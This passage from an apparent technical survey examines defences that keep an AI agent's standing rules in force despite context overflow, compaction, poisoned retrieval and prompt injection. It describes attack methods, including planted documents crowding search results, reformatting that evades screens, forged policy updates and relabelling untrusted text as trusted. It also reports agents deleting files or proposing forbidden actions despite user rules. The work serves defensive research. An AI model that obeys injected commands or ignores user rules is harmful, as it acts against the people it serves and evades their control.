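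A cap could be more useful combined with voting. In the RobustRAG defence, the model answers separately from small groups of passages, and the system combines the answers. Zhurekbay and colleagues found that this cut their passage's success rate against Mistral-7B from 89% to 17% on one set of questions, but the passage still succeeded 42% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B on another. Voting fails when planted documents fill most of the slots, as they did in Pathak and Sharma's attack. A cap could prevent that by keeping untrusted documents in the minority. Voting also takes several model calls per question and makes it harder to answer questions that need facts from different passages.

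Karunanidhi did not build the quota, and the other defences discussed here screen, rerank, delay or vote without reserving places by source. The case for quotas therefore still rests on arithmetic rather than measured answers. A good first test would rerun Karunanidhi's three stores with caps from zero to three and compare accuracy with the table above. Whatever the result, standing rules shouldn't depend on a similarity search, because software can always return the ones that apply.

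### Removing look-alikes

Planted documents often resemble one another, so a search could limit them by favouring variety. *Maximal marginal relevance* (MMR) picks the most relevant document first, then repeatedly adds the document that scores highest on relevance minus similarity to those already chosen. Sung and colleagues found that MMR left exposure unchanged. At least one planted document still reached the top ten for every SciFact query and 91% of NFCorpus queries.

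That measure can understate MMR's effect, though, because the method always keeps the top result, which was often a planted document. Exposure would stay the same even if MMR removed the other four. Ranking quality on SciFact rose from 0.183 to 0.234, which suggests that some evidence moved up. MMR may be a fast way to limit crowding by near-copies, at about 1.5 milliseconds per query, but it can't keep out the first copy.

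Removing exact duplicates helps even less, because attackers can have a model write each document separately. Mohanty and colleagues cite earlier work in which duplicate removal caught none of the documents written this way.

Another option is to reject documents that contain nearly every word of the query. This removed all the planted documents that repeated the full question. Without an attack, ranking quality fell slightly on SciFact, from 0.465 to 0.440, but halved on NFCorpus, from 0.267 to 0.134. NFCorpus queries have only about 2.5 significant words on average, so relevant documents often contain all of them. Planted documents with four of the query's words still got into the SciFact results 78% of the time.

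### Holding back new documents

An operator can also check documents before the search can return them, but it is hard to know what to check for. Mohanty and colleagues built a screen for planted documents, then evaded it on all 500 test documents by changing only the formatting. Once past the screen, the attack succeeded on 62% of questions in one test set, compared with 56% against a system with no defence.

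Pathak and Sharma argue that screening documents on arrival can't work against a planted group, because the group looks like a legitimate upload on an unusual topic. Their best classifier caught 4.2% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%. The argument applies to screens that compare documents with one another and with a fixed set of sample queries, but not to checks on who sent the documents.

Waiting to see which queries retrieved the new documents produced much better results. Many different queries retrieve a genuine upload, while a planted group tends to appear only for the one query it targets. A detector using this signal and the age of the documents caught every attack at the same false alarm rate. It would be weaker against an attacker who targets a popular question, waits until the documents no longer count as new, or sends fake queries to simulate demand. Limiting uploads per account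 doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can upload ten documents from ten accounts.

Checking new documents takes time, and they can do harm before the check finishes. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) made new documents searchable immediately but hid any that hadn't passed a check within one second. When checks ran late, this cut the number of times the search returned a planted document from 34 to 7. The number of places in the results that clean documents lost fell by the same amount.

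During the backlog, the deadline also made all six clean documents in every test disappear before their checks finished, typically for about five seconds. Keeping documents hidden until they pass avoids both problems, but it delayed their first appearance by 6.3 seconds. Few repository or mailbox agents need new documents that quickly, so checking first is the better choice for them.

Both policies are limited by the accuracy of the check, since a deadline does not stop a planted document that passes it. The detector that Xu and colleagues tested caught 125 of 128 documents made with a known method, but only 4 of 64 made with a variation of that method. It also wrongly refused 65 of 320 clean documents.

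### When the source label is wrong

Penalties and quotas depend on labels that record where each document came from. If an attacker can obtain a trusted label, planted documents can take the places reserved for trusted ones. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon found that misleading documents with false source labels were harder to suppress. The software should therefore set the label from the account or channel that delivered the document, never from its wording. Aegis applies a version of this rule by letting a writer give a memory at most the writer's own level of trust.

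An integration can also wrongly label a legitimate source as untrusted. Karunanidhi's last test amounts to this case, and under the stronger penalty the source dropped out of the results. A quota reduces the harm from this kind of error.

The hardest case is untrusted text that gets relabeled as trusted. Suppose the repository agent reads a stranger's ticket claiming that verification succeeded, and saves that claim in a note. If the software labels the note as the agent's own work, the stranger's claim becomes trusted. Karunanidhi cites work by Yedidel Louck arguing that an attacker can do this by having the agent summarize the text, having a trusted tool repeat it, or making several sources agree.

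*MAP-Graph* (2026), a memory design for groups of agents, addresses this by recording which sources and earlier memories each new memory came from. It first excludes memories that the requesting agent has no permission to read. It then multiplies similarity by a trust score that falls if any ancestor was untrusted, and returns the top five. Inheriting labels is a sound idea, but the multiplication could rank useful notes too low to be retrieved, as other penalties do. A quota on untrusted notes could use the same labels without that effect. Even then, because labels are inherited, an agent that reads untrusted text all day will produce mostly untrusted notes, and those notes will compete for the few places the quota allows.

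## Reserving space for standing rules inside the context

An application can protect standing rules by reserving space for them in the context window before adding other text, much as a quota on retrieval slots stops untrusted documents from taking every place in the search results.

Santos-Grueiro requires that, if the applicable rules fit their reserved space, changing the untrusted content must not change how the rules appear to the model, though it may change the rest of the input. If the rules don't fit, the software must stop instead of shortening, weakening or dropping any of them.

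A developer can test this without calling a model by assembling the input for a late step twice, once with the real build log and once with a log ten times as long, and comparing the text of the rules. Any difference in that text is a defect. Passing the test shows only that the rules reach the model intact. The model may still neglect a rule, because reserving space keeps the rules in the context but doesn't ensure that the model attends to them.

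### From a recorded rule to a model call

The procedure has six steps:

1. Record each rule, with its source, outside the conversation.
2. Select the rules that could apply to the current request.
3. Reserve space for them.
4. Insert them word for word.
5. Check that the set is complete and fits.
6. Stop if it does not.

The repository agent's record would hold the maintainer's exact words, the account that sent them, the repository they cover, the action they restrict and the condition that lifts the restriction. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) advises collecting rules from trusted messages before any untrusted text enters the context, so that a planted command can't influence the list.

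Selection is harder than it looks, because the software has to choose the rules before the model chooses an action. Santos-Grueiro's solution is to consider every action that the available tools allow:

rules to include = union of rules(a), for every possible action a

If the agent has a delete tool, the reserved space includes the ban on deletion, even when the maintainer has only asked for a spelling correction. Choosing rules this way uses tokens on some that turn out not to matter, but it is safer than guessing which ones will. A developer who removes tools that a task doesn't need also shortens the list of rules.

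The instruction "Don't delete anything in this repo" becomes unclear once the conversation that identified the repository is no longer in the context, so the software should add the repository's identifier next to the original words.

The term "preflight check" refers to two different tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a token check before every call. The software counts the assembled prompt's tokens with the model's own tokenizer, compares the total with the window minus the reserved output, and compresses, truncates or raises an error if the prompt is too long. The exact tokenizer matters because rules of thumb such as four characters per token can be wrong by 20% to 40% for code. A token check only establishes that the prompt fits, so software that truncates the prompt could cut a standing rule and still pass. A preflight check for standing rules also compares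 the list of selected rules with the text about to go to the model.

The same check can cover mandatory evidence. The AI judge in *Delivered, Not Used* (2026), a study of agent memory, can start only when its prompts, tool descriptions and mandatory evidence fit the input budget, with space reserved for the output. For the repository agent, the mandatory evidence would be the verification report.

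Santos-Grueiro suggests ways to stop without abandoning the task: splitting it, requesting more space, referring it to a person, or blocking actions that affect outside systems. If only those actions were blocked, the repository agent could still read logs and draft a report.

### Dividing up the 128,000-token window

The agent in the earlier example had 97,000 tokens left after fixed overhead and reserved output, to hold 3,000 tokens of rules and 141,000 of candidate data. Suppose the developer reserves 5,000 tokens for rules and divides the remaining 92,000 among the data sources.

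| Source | Candidate tokens | Limit | Tokens included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with the maintainer | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Vetted evidence, such as verification reports | 6,000 | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Project files | 45,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| Build logs | 60,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| Tickets and comments from strangers | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 141,000 | 92,000 | 90,000 |

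Quotas don't create space, so the assembler still leaves out 51,000 tokens. But if a stranger's pull request produces another 100,000 tokens of build logs, pressure rises from 1.5 to 2.6, and the new logs can displace only other logs, not the rules, the maintainer's messages or the verification reports.

Fixed quotas waste some space. Here 2,000 tokens of the rule allotment and 2,000 of the evidence allotment go unused, although the software could let other content use them until a new rule or report needs them. As with retrieval slots, the limits should vary with the task, because an agent diagnosing a failed build might need a line from the 32,000 tokens of logs that the quota excluded.

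The rules can also exceed their allotment while the window still has plenty of room. If the organisation adds 2,500 tokens of deployment rules, the total reaches 5,500 and the preflight check fails. The developer could raise the allotment to 6,000 by taking 1,000 tokens from the logs, but untrusted text should never be able to force that choice.

Santos-Grueiro tested quotas on 25 artificial histories that imitate five kinds of agent, at pressures from about 0.5 to 4. Quotas kept the applicable rules intact in all 25, as did pinning. Ordinary truncation failed in 7 of the 10 histories with moderate overflow and in all 10 with severe overflow. The test didn't run a model, so it confirms that quotas keep the rules in the context but doesn't show that agents behave better as a result.

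### What pinning achieved

Of these designs, pinning has the best behavioural evidence. In Chen's version, the software also checks after every compaction that the new context still contains the rule. It has to check every time because losses build up. In a test without pinning, violations rose from zero to 78% over four rounds of compaction.

With pinning, none of Chen's seven models broke a rule, even when an attacker tried to displace it. The pinned text took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. At 47 tokens per rule, the 3,000 tokens of rules in the example would be about 64 rules.

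Agents also did slightly more permitted work with pinning. Chen asked three models to perform allowed versions of the forbidden actions, such as emailing a colleague or making a purchase below the spending limit. The models completed 99% of these with pinning and 90% with the policy in its original place in the full history. Stating the rule separately may make its limits clearer.

A test with no violations doesn't rule out risk. In a larger repeat, the 95% interval still included true violation rates of up to 1.4%, which would matter for an agent that takes hundreds of risky actions. Chen's tasks also each ended with a single request, while the mailbox agent had many chances to delete something. It sometimes did so even after the user restated the rule, and pinning might not have prevented this, since it would have added much the same words to the context.

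### Why labelling text as untrusted can't restore a rule

A common defence against prompt injection marks everything the agent reads from outside as untrusted data. Chen compared a prompt that does this with pinning, using three models and five organisational policies. The table shows how often agents broke the policy.

| Defence | After ordinary compaction | After a planted command to the summariser |
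|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 42% |
| Label outside text as untrusted data | 43% | 45% |
| Pin the policy | 0% | 0% |
| Put the policy in the system message | 0% | 0% |

Labelling did no better than having no defence, because the policy was missing from the model's input. A label can make the model give less authority to text in the input, but it can't restore a rule that the summary left out, such as a ban on emailing outsiders.

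Labels may still help when the rule is present and a planted command contradicts it. The comparison did not test that case, so it isn't evidence against labelling in general. A system that can both lose rules from its context and receive injected instructions needs pinning as well as a defence against injection.

Putting rules in the system message worked as well as pinning them, so developers who know their rules in advance can put them there. Pinning is for rules that arrive later, from users, memories or files.

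### Extracting rules from a conversation

Pinning requires a list of rules, which users seldom provide. Asking the summariser to preserve their constraints is not a good substitute. Salle and colleagues used a summary prompt to explicitly request constraints that should persist, but GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.7 of the three anti-cheating rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5.

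*Lost in Context Compaction* uses a separate *rule extractor* to keep standing rules through compaction. After each user message, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, looks for instructions meant to last beyond the current task and adds them to a list. It reads only the user's messages and the assistant's previous reply, which it uses to work out what phrases such as "do that going forward" refer to. When the history is compacted, the software attaches the list to the end of the summary.

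The extractor kept more than 90% of the rules in each setting. As in the paper's other tests, compliance means choosing the obedient answer from a pair, so random guessing would score about 50%.

| Setting | Rules kept by the extractor | Compliance, summary alone | Compliance, list added | Compliance, original rule added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-using agent | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% | 98.4% |
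| Research agent | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| Chat | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% | 94.4% |

Processing was fast. A 100,000-token history took 0.03 seconds with one user message and about 13 seconds with 257.

The extractor would probably keep fewer rules in ordinary conversation than these rates suggest. The test rules opened with "For the rest of this session", the kind of cue the extractor looks for. Summer Yue's "don't action until I tell you to" had no such opening. The extractor was also weakest on rules about actions, such as a ban on sending email, which are often the most harmful to lose. It kept 88.2% of them on average and 82.7% in chat.

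The extractor also rewrites each rule in the list as one standard sentence and saves a short quotation from the user as evidence. Inserting the quotation alongside the rewritten sentence would guard against losing a qualifier in the rewriting.

### Knowledge Triage

*Knowledge Triage*, from Zerhoudi and colleagues, extends the same idea to everything an agent stores. It sorts each item into one of five types and compresses each type differently.

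| Type | Example | Treatment during compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | A ban on prescribing an unsafe drug | Keep exactly |
| Procedure | The command that runs the tests | Keep exactly |
| Belief | What the server's interface looks like | Compress |
| Preference | Two-space indentation | Compress |
| Past event | Yesterday's change to the login code | Replace with a placeholder |

Its compaction algorithm, TypeCompact, works as follows:

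1. A classifier estimates how likely each item is to be a constraint and multiplies the estimate by a weight for the source.
2. Items above a threshold go into a protected group, along with procedures and any item the classifier can't place.
3. The software removes duplicates. If the protected group alone exceeds the budget, it returns "unsafe" and stops.
4. The remaining items share whatever space is left.
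5. A verifier looks for each constraint in the result and restores any that are missing. If there is no room to restore them, it also returns "unsafe".

The *minimum safe budget* is the total length of the constraints and procedures. If the repository agent had 3,000 tokens of constraints and 4,000 of procedures, it would need 7,000, so the 5,000-token allotment in the example would be too small.

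Zerhoudi and colleagues tested the method on agents' instruction files. It kept all the constraints when it halved the text, 95% at a quarter of the original length and 80% at a tenth. After five rounds of halving, it had kept 96%, compared with 10% for Claude Code's compaction command. But it lost other information. At half length, it kept about 50% of beliefs, compared with 75% for plain truncation.

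The 96% figure counts only constraints the classifier had recognised. Zerhoudi and colleagues' recommended classifier finds about 93% of constraints, so the true figure would be about 89% if every missed one were lost. The advantage also depends on how tight the budget is. Their version of an earlier design, which scores every type of item on one scale, kept 99% of constraints at half length but only 43% at a tenth.

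Finding the constraints is hard because many are not phrased as rules. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" rules out prescribing that drug without using a word such as "never". About half the safety sentences in a sample of US drug labels took this form. An ordinary classifier built on GPT-5.4-mini recognised 62% of such statements, and searching for set phrases found none. The recommended classifier estimates whether removing the sentence would make some action more dangerous, and it recognised 90%. It takes about 0.9 seconds per item, but each item needs classifying only once.

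The method also improved behaviour. Agents passed 97.0% of 200 medical scenarios with TypeCompact and 92.5% with a policy summarised by Claude Sonnet 4.6. In an airline customer-service test, agents completed 26.5% of tasks with TypeCompact and 15.4% with a policy truncated to about the same length. They completed 34.2% with the full policy, although the difference from TypeCompact could be due to chance.

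Knowledge Triage applies the same principle to search. Its retrieval operator, TypeRetrieve, first returns every constraint whose topic matches the query, then fills the remaining slots by similarity. Zerhoudi and colleagues tested it on a store of 1,033 items in which an average of 12 constraints applied to each query. With 20 slots, TypeRetrieve returned 96% of the applicable constraints, compared with 67% for an ordinary dense search. With 50 slots, the figures were 100% and 91%.

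The score is good largely because the same topic tags determined both which constraints applied and which ones the software returned. A deployed system could attach the wrong tag. Also, when constraints fill 12 of the 20 slots, only eight remain for evidence, so the repository agent could have all its rules but not the verification report. Giving rules their own space outside the search avoids this.

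### What a preflight check prevents

Pinning keeps other text from displacing the rules, but the rules themselves may not fit. Santos-Grueiro built 48 cases to test this and counted how often the software would call the model with some applicable rules missing. The last column shows the number of times the software stopped even though the applicable rules would have fitted in their original wording.

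| Method | Continued with incomplete rules | Stopped | Unnecessary stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert applicable rules, no check | 25 | 0 | None |
| The same, with some extra space | 20 | 0 | None |
| Insert applicable rules, with check | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Insert every rule, with check | 0 | 48 | 23 |
| ControlCapsule, compact format | 0 | 27 | 2 |
| ControlCapsule, verbose format | 0 | 31 | 6 |

The check turned all 25 silent failures into stops. Adding space without a check only reduced the number of silent failures to 20. Selecting relevant rules also mattered, because software that required every rule to be included stopped in all 48 cases.

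Santos-Grueiro's own fuller design, *ControlCapsule*, adds structured records of each rule and a check on the model's proposed actions. It prevented silent failures no better than the simple check, and its extra formatting caused a few unnecessary stops. Santos-Grueiro therefore treats exact insertion with a preflight check as the baseline that more elaborate designs must beat.

The 48 cases were designed to cause overload, so they don't show how often a deployed agent would stop. They also didn't involve a model. Stopping always interrupts the task, but it may not prevent any harm, because a missing rule doesn't always lead to harm. Stopping still seems worthwhile for an agent about to delete files, but a warning may be enough for one that only answers questions.

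A preflight check can search for exact text only if the software inserts rules word for word. If a summariser may rephrase them, a model has to judge whether the meaning is preserved. In tests with 120 deliberately introduced faults, Shah and Kathrotia found that exact-text checks missed ten, all of them rules lost through paraphrasing. Adding model-based checks reduced the misses to two. But a model that reads untrusted text while checking can be targeted by an injected instruction, which is another reason to prefer exact wording.

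### How protected rules still fail

**Forged updates.** An attacker can leave a pinned rule in place and falsely claim that it has been cancelled. Chen planted a fake operator policy update in the recent part of the context, saying that it replaced the pinned rules. Violations rose from zero to 17%. With an added note that conversation and tool content could not override the pinned rule, the rate was 10%. Each condition had 60 runs, so the difference is about ten violations versus six, which could be chance.

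A forged message that claims to update a pinned rule is an injected instruction, since the original rule is still in the input. Pinning can't fully prevent this attack because the model receives both the genuine rule and the forgery as text. The software should therefore change the stored rule only through a separate channel, such as a settings page that requires a login. The model may still follow a forged message, so dangerous actions also need a check outside the model.

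Source labels inside the text are no safer. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which one planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Matching each tool result to the call that produced it prevented this.

Chen's method applies only to stated rules that software can quote. If the maintainer rejects three proposed deletions in a row, a person might infer that the agent should stop proposing them, but the software has no sentence to pin. The extractor in *Lost in Context Compaction* deliberately ignores one-off corrections and discards uncertain cases. An agent could instead ask, "Should I treat this as a standing rule?" and pin the answer.

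**Misclassified text.** If a classifier lets untrusted text into the protected group, that text can again displace trusted instructions. Knowledge Triage gives system text a weight of 1.5 and retrieved text 0.6, which makes it harder for retrieved text to qualify but not impossible. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a retrieved sentence would qualify whenever the classifier was at least 83% sure it was a constraint. An attacker could fill a document with sentences that sound like safety rules until the protected group overflowed and the agent stopped. Zerhoudi and colleagues tested compaction on ordinary instruction files, not hostile ones.

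It is safer to check a text's source before classifying it. Santos-Grueiro allows a classifier to rank rules by relevance but never to give text authority. A system could protect vetted facts, such as a penicillin allergy in a tool result from a medical database, in a separate evidence allotment so that they don't use up the space for rules. Having the classifier read only user messages also helps, though a user may paste in a stranger's email.

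**Outdated rules.** The extractor only adds rules to its list, so if the maintainer lifts the deletion ban, the old rule stays and the agent may keep obeying it, as models often did in Zhu and Yuan's test. Each record therefore needs a status showing whether the rule still applies. Shah and Kathrotia cite a system that tracks which part of an instruction each permission comes from and, when the instruction is revised, withdraws only the permissions affected. The system improved safety and task completion with three models, but on only two tasks. Salle and colleagues say that tests with changing instructions are still needed.

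**Too many trusted rules.** When the rules alone exceed their budget, stopping protects the system but leaves the work undone. Selecting rules more narrowly or enlarging the budget may be enough. Otherwise the software can split the task. Knowledge Triage does this with an operator that divides a large body of knowledge into parts and copies each constraint into every part it covers. In tests on 200 sets of agent instructions, every part kept all the constraints that applied to it, whereas splitting by length alone left some part without an applicable constraint in 93% of the sets. Copying added 14.5% to the text on average. Most sets needed no copies, but the worst more than tripled in length.

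### Comparing the designs

| Design | Budget protected | Best evidence | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning | Window tokens and summary length | No violations in seven models, for about 47 tokens | Forged updates, and rules that nobody stated |
| Rule extractor with a separate list | Summary length | 90% to 95% of rules kept | Misses some rules about actions and keeps outdated ones |
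| Knowledge Triage, compaction | Summary length | 96% of recognised constraints kept after five rounds | Depends on the classifier and may protect untrusted text |
| Knowledge Triage, retrieval | Retrieval slots | All applicable constraints returned with 50 slots | Depends on topic tags and leaves fewer slots for evidence |
| Quotas by source | Window tokens | Rules intact in 25 artificial histories | No behavioural test, and a cap may exclude useful text |
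| Preflight check with a stop | Window tokens reserved for rules | Silent failures fell from 25 of 48 cases to none | Interrupts work when trusted rules don't fit |
| Labelling untrusted data | None | Violations of 43% to 45%, no better than no defence | Can't restore a missing rule |

For a system with a short, known list of rules, the system message and a preflight check are probably enough. An agent that takes new rules from users during long sessions also needs an extractor and a way to retire old rules. Showing users the list would help, since they are most likely to notice that the extractor has missed a rule or changed its meaning. Knowledge Triage is more complex and makes the most sense when rules are scattered through a large store of other material and nobody has listed them.

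## Separating contexts and enforcing rules outside the model

A pinned rule still shares the model's context window with everything the agent reads, and the model may fail to follow it. A developer can avoid this by sending untrusted text to a separate model call, so that it never enters the window that holds the rules. Software can also check each action before it runs, which works even if the model no longer follows the rule.

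Isolation is not yet common. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found no deliberate isolation policy in the agents it examined. Successive tool calls left their results in the same context.

### A separate model for reading

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger a harmful action once a model has read it. In one of these, the *dual LLM* pattern, a privileged model receives the instructions, plans the work and uses tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. It returns either a tightly restricted value, such as a number, or a named variable that the privileged model can pass on without seeing its contents. Ordinary software fills in the contents when a tool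 runs.

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, extends this approach. According to *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), the privileged model turns the user's request into a program before any tool runs. A quarantined model interprets the tool outputs, which the privileged model never sees. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and software checks that record before each tool call.

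Suppose a user asks such an agent to email today's schedule to a named manager. The program reads the calendar, has the quarantined model format the entries, and sends the result to the manager's address. A command planted in the calendar could change the body of the email, but not the recipient. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* reaches the same conclusion formally. An injection can't add a tool call to a dual-LLM agent, but it can cause a wrong answer, which the plan then uses.

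These designs target injection, but they should also limit displacement, because a log can't push a rule out of a window it never enters.

Two designs from 2026 develop the idea differently. Girrens and Wang's SPA calls its planner once per request and never lets it revise the plan. SPA stores the results for later requests, but shows future planners only a description of each one. In *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the main agent decides what to do after each step. Before calling a tool, it lists the fields and data types the result should contain. A worker with its own context window reads the raw output and returns a small structured object, and the software then discards the worker's window. Wen and colleagues designed AgentSys to reduce clutter in the main agent's context as well as to stop injections.

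### The repository agent with a reader

The repository agent in the earlier example had room for 94,000 tokens of data and 141,000 tokens of candidates, so its pressure was 1.5. Build logs and strangers' tickets made up 80,000 of those tokens. Suppose they consist of 40 documents and the developer adds a reader:

1. The main agent receives the standing rules, the maintainer's messages, the vetted evidence, the project files and a numbered list of the 40 documents.
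2. For each log, it asks whether the build passed and for the number of the first failing test. For each ticket, it asks for a category from a fixed list.
3. A reader with an empty window and no tools receives one document and the definitions of the fields.
4. Software rejects any answer that has the wrong type or is too long.
5. The main agent receives 40 answers of about 50 tokens each and continues the cleanup.

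The main agent now has 63,000 tokens of data, and its pressure is 0.67. The pressure stays at 0.67 even if a stranger's pull request adds 100,000 tokens to the logs.

| Budget | Do raw logs and tickets still compete for it? |
|---|---|
| Main agent's window and attention | No, only the short answers do |
| Main agent's summary length | No, only the short answers do |
| Main agent's reasoning and output tokens | Not directly, because a planted puzzle would use up the reader's tokens |
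| Reader's window | Yes, with the question and the field definitions |
| Retrieval slots | Yes, because the search runs before the reader |

The reader can still miss a failing test if the log is longer than its window and the part containing the test gets cut. A planted sentence could also make the reader report that a build passed. The reader can't delete anything, but the main agent might after receiving that report. The main agent should therefore get verification results directly from the service that produces them.

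The main agent also learns only what it asked for. If it asks only for the number of the failing test, it won't learn that the build failed because the disk was full. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar loss in a coding agent that receives third-party documentation only as a strictly formatted list of functions with names of up to 30 characters. The format leaves little room for a planted command but also removes the explanations and examples that a programmer would want.

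### One context for each document

When a task involves many similar documents, a system can process each one in a separate model call. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that looks for invoices. Each call reads one file and returns only whether it is an invoice, so a command planted in one file can cause the model to misclassify that file but can't affect the others.

RobustRAG, the voting defence for retrieved passages, also works this way. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) usually give each of ten passages its own model call. For multiple-choice questions, software then counts the votes. An attacker who adds p passages displaces the p lowest-ranked ones from the results, so the guarantee counts only the votes of passages that are certain to remain. The result is safe if the leading answer is ahead by more than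 p votes.

For example, if one planted passage displaces one of the original ten, nine remain. If six of those support one answer, two support another and one gives no answer, the planted passage can at most narrow the vote to six to three. If the nine split five to four, the planted passage could produce a tie, so the leading answer is not guaranteed to win.

For open-ended questions, RobustRAG collects keywords from the separate answers, discards those that appear in too few answers, and has the model write a final answer from the rest. On one set of news questions, a small model answered 71% correctly with this method and 69% with ordinary retrieval. Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer to 38% of the questions, whatever a single planted passage contained. Across their tests, RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

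The guarantee disappears when half the passages are planted. Voting also needs several good passages that agree, so it suits questions that many independent sources can answer. The repository agent has only one verification report, and a ticket that falsely reports success would get as many votes as that report.

### How the text returns to the shared window

Isolation keeps raw text out of the main window, but the readers' answers still enter it. If the 40 readers each return a 1,000-token report, the main agent's pressure rises from 0.67 to 1.07, and some content must be dropped. AgentSys accepts any answer that is valid JSON, a common format for structured data, but this check doesn't limit the length of text fields. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that such fields can still contain an attacker's words. A developer should therefore set a maximum length for every field and prefer numbers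 and fixed categories to free text.

Short answers also add up. If a stranger opens 1,000 tickets and each produces a 50-token answer, the answers add 50,000 tokens and raise the pressure to 1.2. Software can prevent this by counting the tickets in each category and passing on only the totals.

Research subagents are harder to restrict because their purpose is to return detailed findings. In *CORPGEN* (2026), a research agent browses the web in its own context and returns a structured report to the main agent. This keeps its intermediate reasoning out of the main agent's context window, but the reports accumulate there.

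The main agent's history also grows, and the software may eventually compact it. A rule the maintainer typed in message 40 then remains only if the summary includes it, as in an agent without subagents. Zerhoudi and colleagues warn that if a planner loses rules when it summarises its context before delegating, the agents it delegates to won't receive those rules either. The main agent therefore still needs pinned rules and a preflight check. SPA gives each new planner records of earlier requests, so a rule from Monday can reach Tuesday's plan only if those records include it.

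### Each context needs its own rules

A subagent can lack a rule that the main agent still has. According to *SmoothAgent* (2026), the main agent typically writes an instruction for the subtask, and the subagent starts in a clean context with that instruction and its own system prompt. If the instruction is "remove the old build files" and doesn't mention the maintainer's ban, the ban is missing from the subagent's context, just as it would be if a bad summary had left it out.

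AgentSys has a similar gap. Its workers receive neither the user's request nor the conversation, but they can call tools. A separate model uses the user's initial request and a list of earlier calls to check any worker call that could have side effects. Those inputs would not include a ban the maintainer added later in the conversation. The check doesn't cover the main agent's own calls either.

The splitting test by Zerhoudi and colleagues shows how easily rules become separated from the material they govern. Each part was limited to a quarter of the original length, and a part counted as missing a rule if it contained something the rule covered but not the rule itself.

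| Method | Parts missing a rule, on average | Sets with at least one such part | Added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split by length | 32% | 93% | 0% |
| Split by topic | 13% | 40% | 0% |
| Copy each rule into every part it covers | 0% | 0% | 14.5% |

Splitting by topic helps but isn't enough, because some rules apply to several topics. The zeros in the last row follow from the method, since the same section headings determined both where each rule applied and where the software copied it. The experiment is good evidence that uniform splitting separates rules from their subjects, but it doesn't show how often a subagent would then break a rule, because it only divided stored text and didn't run any subagents.

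The software that starts a subagent should attach the rules, since the main agent may leave them out. As in a single context, the software can select rules based on the subagent's tools. A reader without tools doesn't need the deletion ban, but it does need the ban on customer names in reports if the maintainer has set one. Selecting only the relevant rules also saves money, since copying all 3,000 tokens of the example's rules into 40 readers would add 120,000 tokens of processing.

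### What isolation costs

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while attackers plant commands in the material the agents read. Wen and colleagues used it to compare several designs, all running on GPT-4o-mini.

| Design | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.5% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
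| CaMeL | 30.0% | 33.4% | 0% |
| AgentSys, isolation only | 56.1% | 52.6% | 2.2% |
| AgentSys, complete | 64.4% | 52.9% | 0.8% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but when there were no attacks it completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. The test used GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model, and a stronger one would probably write better programs for CaMeL to run.

Girrens and Wang found that SPA completed 53.0% of AgentDojo tasks without its information-flow check and 29.0% with it. Both versions kept tool outputs away from the planner, so the drop came from the check, which rejects a plan if untrusted data could influence a protected action. Many ordinary tasks require such influence, such as paying the amount on an invoice. A developer concerned only with displacement could therefore separate the contexts without applying this check to every action. Separation would still limit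 the planner, because it can't adapt to tool outputs it doesn't receive.

The evidence is weak for Wen and colleagues' argument that a cleaner context also helps the main agent do its work. The complete AgentSys system beat the undefended agent by only 0.8 percentage points, less than one task on the 97-task benchmark, and isolation alone lowered the completion rate by 7 points.

None of these AgentDojo experiments tested whether a standing rule survives a long session. The attack results for CaMeL, SPA and AgentSys only measure resistance to injected instructions, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' catalogue contains no measurements. RobustRAG's guarantee accounts for displaced passages but not displaced rules. The case for separate contexts as a defence against displacement therefore rests on how they divide the budgets. A direct test would run the mailbox experiment from *Lost in Context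 Compaction* with a separate reader for the emails and count the unauthorised deletions.

### Checking the action in software

All these designs still rely on a model to follow the rules it receives. A *deterministic check* is ordinary code that applies a rule to each tool call before the call runs. Santos-Grueiro stores every rule as a record with fixed fields. The maintainer's ban could look like this:

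| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Subject | The repository agent |
| Action | Delete |
| Object | Release artifacts in this repository, identified by its permanent ID |
| Effect | Forbid unless the condition is met |
| Condition | Verification succeeded for the same release |
| Evidence | The result stored by the verification service |

When the model proposes a deletion, the software compares the call with the record, looks up the verification result and blocks the call if verification has not succeeded, regardless of the model's explanation. An unverified deletion therefore fails even if the assembler dropped the rule, a summariser weakened it or a planted command contradicted it.

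Santos-Grueiro tested such a guard in seven short workflows with very small inputs, of 96 to 512 tokens.

| Models | Treatment of the rule | Runs with a forbidden proposal | Runs with a forbidden action after the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six commercial models | Ordinary truncation | 28.0% | 0% |
| Six commercial models | Exact rule placed last | 13.7% | 0% |
| Three small open models | Ordinary truncation | 25.0% | 0% |
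| Three small open models | Rule pinned | 40.5% | 0% |

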